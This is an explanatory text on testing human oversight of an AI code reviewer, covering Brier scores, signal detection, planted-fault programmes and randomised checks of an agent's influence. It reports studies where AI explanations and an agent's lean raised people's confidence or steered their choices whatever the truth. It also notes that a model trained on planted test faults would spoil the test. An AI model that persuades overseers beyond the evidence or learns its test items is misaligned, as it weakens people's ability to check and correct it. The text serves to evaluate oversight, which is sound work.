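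This benchmark covers only the AI's verdict, because a benchmark for the explanation would need the rates at which explanations of safe and unsafe changes pass the overseer's check. Even for the verdict, the result is only as reliable as the AI's record. If she and the AI tend to miss the same faults and the true likelihood ratio is 1.5, she revised her belief more than four times as much as she should have.

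A firm should look at the spread of these figures as well as the average, because revising too much and revising too little can cancel out. Participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues adjusted their beliefs about an AI's accuracy about half as much as they should have, so they would score roughly 0.5. A reviewer who revises twice as much as she should on half the changes and not at all on the rest would average a perfect 1, even though she revised by the wrong amount every time.

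Another check, which doesn't require knowing which changes are safe, is whether reviewers' average confidence rises after they read explanations. If their first estimates were calibrated, evidence cannot be expected to raise the average. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 1,000 changes a 60% chance of being safe. The AI should call 660 of them safe and 340 unsafe. She ends at 82% for the 660 and 18% for the 340, so her average is still 60%. If reviewers' average confidence keeps rising after they read explanations, either their first estimates were too low or the explanations persuade them whether or not the change is safe.

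*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports that after participants read an AI's analysis, their belief in the answers rose in 35.9% of cases and fell in 5.1%. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because their accuracy also rose, from 45.7% to 57.5%. However, all but one of the models also did some harm.

For estimates of quantities, such as the share of tumour cells in a sample, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a fraction of the distance between it and their first estimate. When that distance is small, a small change can produce a large weight. A pathologist who starts at 38%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 42% has a weight of 2 after moving only four percentage points. Palod and colleagues cite a more basic objection from Schemmer and colleagues, that the measure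 does not show whether people can tell good advice from bad. A pathologist who gives every suggestion a weight of 0.5 has the same average as one who gives good suggestions a weight of 0.9 and an equal number of bad ones a weight of 0.1.

### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Once outcomes are known, a firm can draw a calibration curve. It groups a reviewer's credences that changes are safe into bands, then plots the average credence in each band against the share of changes in that band that proved safe. If she gave 100 changes a 90% chance of being safe and 82 were, that share is 8 percentage points too low. A calibrated reviewer would get a result at least that poor about 1% of the time. If there were only 20 changes and 16 were safe, the figure would be about 13%, so each band needs something like 100 cases.

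The Brier score covers both calibration and discrimination in one number:

Brier score = average of (credence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the change was safe and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Reviewers get the best expected score by reporting their honest credence, so they have no reason to exaggerate.

The score can distinguish a useful explanation from a merely persuasive one. For example, the AI called 660 changes safe, and 540 of them are safe. We assume, as before, that explanations pass a proper check for 80% of the safe changes and 40% of the unsafe ones.

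| What the reviewer does after the verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Ignores the explanations and stays at 82% | 0.149 |
| Checks them, going to 90% after a pass and 60% after a failure | 0.131 |
| Finds them all convincing and goes to 90% every time | 0.155 |

The difference between Brier scores of 0.149 and 0.155 is small, and it would take about 340 changes to distinguish it from chance. But at 90% confidence she approves all 660 changes, including 120 unsafe ones. If merging an unsafe change does nine times as much harm as holding up a safe one, approving them all does 1,080 units of harm, while holding them all up does 540. The Brier score doesn't take the approval threshold into account, so a firm has to add up the harm from the decisions separately.

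A study should collect both overseers' credences and their decisions, because people's decisions do not always follow from their credences. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, which Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, participants did better when they gave probabilities than when they answered yes or no. No single threshold explained how they turned probabilities into yes-or-no answers.

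### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates skill from willingness. It assumes that each AI answer makes an impression of some strength on the reviewer. Right answers make stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, and she accepts everything above some threshold. Her discrimination, called d-prime, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

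d-prime = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The average of the same two z-values measures how readily she accepts answers in general.

Palod and colleagues report recall and precision for each of their groups. As half of the AI's answers were right, these figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

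wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For two-sided explanations, that is 67.7% × 40.9 / 59.1, or 47%.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | d-prime | Readiness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One-sided | 75% | 58% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Two-sided | 68% | 47% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
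| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The directly published rates for wrong answers differ from the derived ones by about a point, which does not change the pattern.

People who read reasoning traces told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read two-sided explanations, and differed mainly in being readier to accept answers. Under the model, if they had been as strict as the two-sided group, they would have accepted 69% of the right answers, compared with that group's 68%. The calculation therefore does not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Summaries also moved both rates in the right direction, though by less than two-sided explanations did.

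A warning might have made the readers of traces just as strict, but nobody tested that.

With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, each d-prime has a margin of error of about 0.35, or more if the same person's answers tend to be similar. Even the gap between reasoning traces and no explanation could be due to chance.

In the earlier comparison of accuracy with detection, the invented reviewer who defers makes more correct decisions than the one who works independently, but her d-prime is lower (1.2 compared with 2.1).

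### Influence where no answer is wrong

All of these measures, apart from the check on average credence and the weight of advice, need to know which answers were right. Herdağdelen and colleagues make the same point about the usual measures of over-reliance. Their trial avoided the problem by leaving each agent's preference to a coin flip. The effect of this randomised lean is a difference between two groups:

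influence = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

If analysts had ignored the agent, its influence would have been zero whatever their own preferences, because the coin put people with similar preferences in both groups. For the four analytical choices, its influence was 72 points. That matches the 86% of choices that followed the agent, because if 86% chose A in one group and 14% did in the other, the gap is 72 points.

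The method measures influence but does not show whether the influence was bad. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter when an agent does the work. The trial's 72-point effect contradicts that assumption, but it does not show that any analyst chose badly. Another measure in the trial comes closer to measuring error, because it tracked whether the agent's lean led analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate of the programme's effect. The lean raised the share who did so by 23 points, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

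Randomising which option the agent favours also detects only the influence that differs between the groups. If agents in both groups steered analysts away from a third option, comparing the groups would not reveal it. To find out what analysts would have chosen on their own, researchers need another group that works without an agent.

A firm could use the method on its own reviewers. For the payments change, the agent could recommend, at random, that each reviewer judge the retry code either by completed payments or by double charges. With 100 decisions in each group, the result would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points. Because the random recommendations would affect real work, the firm should limit the test to choices where it would accept either option, and tell staff in advance that some of the advice they get will be randomised.

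### A testing programme for a working firm

In ordinary work, most of the AI's errors stay hidden until they do damage, so a firm has to plant some known errors. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. For code, the best errors to plant are probably real faults that the AI once approved and someone later found. The firm runs each fault through the current AI and keeps those the AI still labels safe, along with its explanations. The firm also adds sound code changes, prepared the same way, to count false alarms, and makes sure no planted fault can be merged after the review.

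Plants also give an estimate of how many real faults get through. Software engineers call this error seeding. Suppose reviewers catch 160 of 200 planted faults and, over the same period, 60 real ones:

estimated real faults = real faults caught × plants / plants caught = 60 × 200 / 160 = 75

About 15 real faults have then escaped. If customers go on to report 40, the plants were easier to spot than the real thing.

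Reviewers who follow the procedure described earlier record a credence before the verdict, after the verdict and after the explanation, so the firm can compute a Brier score for each stage. If the score improves after the verdict but worsens after the explanation, reviewers would do better with the AI's verdicts alone. The firm should score changes with planted faults separately from ordinary ones, because the planted faults raise the share of unsafe changes and would make calibrated reviewers look overconfident.

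Some randomly chosen changes should go to reviewers who have no AI. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) shows why this comparison group is useful. When an AI offered clinicians good treatment plans, 57.2% chose one of them, but so did 29.7% of clinicians who had no AI. With poor plans, the figures were 17.8% and 1.8%. The AI moved choices by about 28 percentage points when its advice was good and 16 when it was poor, but the difference between those shifts was not statistically significant. The study also counted choices adjacent to the AI's plans. A firm that counts only exact matches would miss reviewers who move partway toward the AI's advice.

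The number of cases a firm needs depends on the size of the problem it wants to detect. Suppose reviewers with the AI catch 70% of planted faults and those without it catch 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the firm needs roughly 300 planted faults in each group. A small firm would take years to collect that many cases and might do better to pool its results with other firms.

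Results should report rare, severe errors separately. A reviewer who catches 190 of 200 planted errors has a detection rate of 95%, but the 10 she missed may include most of those that charge customers twice. If the firm plants 20 errors of that kind and she catches them all, her true miss rate for them could still be as high as 14%. The firm should report that upper bound alongside her score of 20 out of 20.

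### Gaming and reviewers who notice the plants

Any of these figures can become misleading once someone's pay depends on it. If a firm rewards only the share of planted faults caught, reviewers can earn the full reward by rejecting everything. If it rewards small revisions, a reviewer who expects the AI to say "safe" can enter a 75% probability of safety when she believes 60%, so that her later revision looks small. The Brier score discourages this, because the false entry worsens her expected score from 0.24 to about 0.26. The review software should also hide the AI's verdict until she has saved her first entry, so that she can't copy it and appear to have reached it independently.

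Managers can also inflate the results by planting mistakes that are easy to find. Someone whose own performance isn't judged by the score should choose the mistakes and keep them from the AI's developer, since a model trained on them would no longer make those mistakes.

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted faults by an odd author name or an old date, and look harder when they see one. The firm can ask them which of the faults they caught were planted. If they guess no better than chance, the catch rate is probably a fair measure of their ordinary work. If they are usually right, it measures only how they perform when they know they are being tested. Turner's doubt about asking people how much they relied on AI does not apply here, because the firm can check every guess.

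Planting faults also changes the reviewers' work by making faults more common. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers who see a planted fault every week may catch more of the real ones too, which is a good reason to keep planting faults. But the measured catch rate applies only while planting continues, and a firm that stops should expect its reviewers to miss more.
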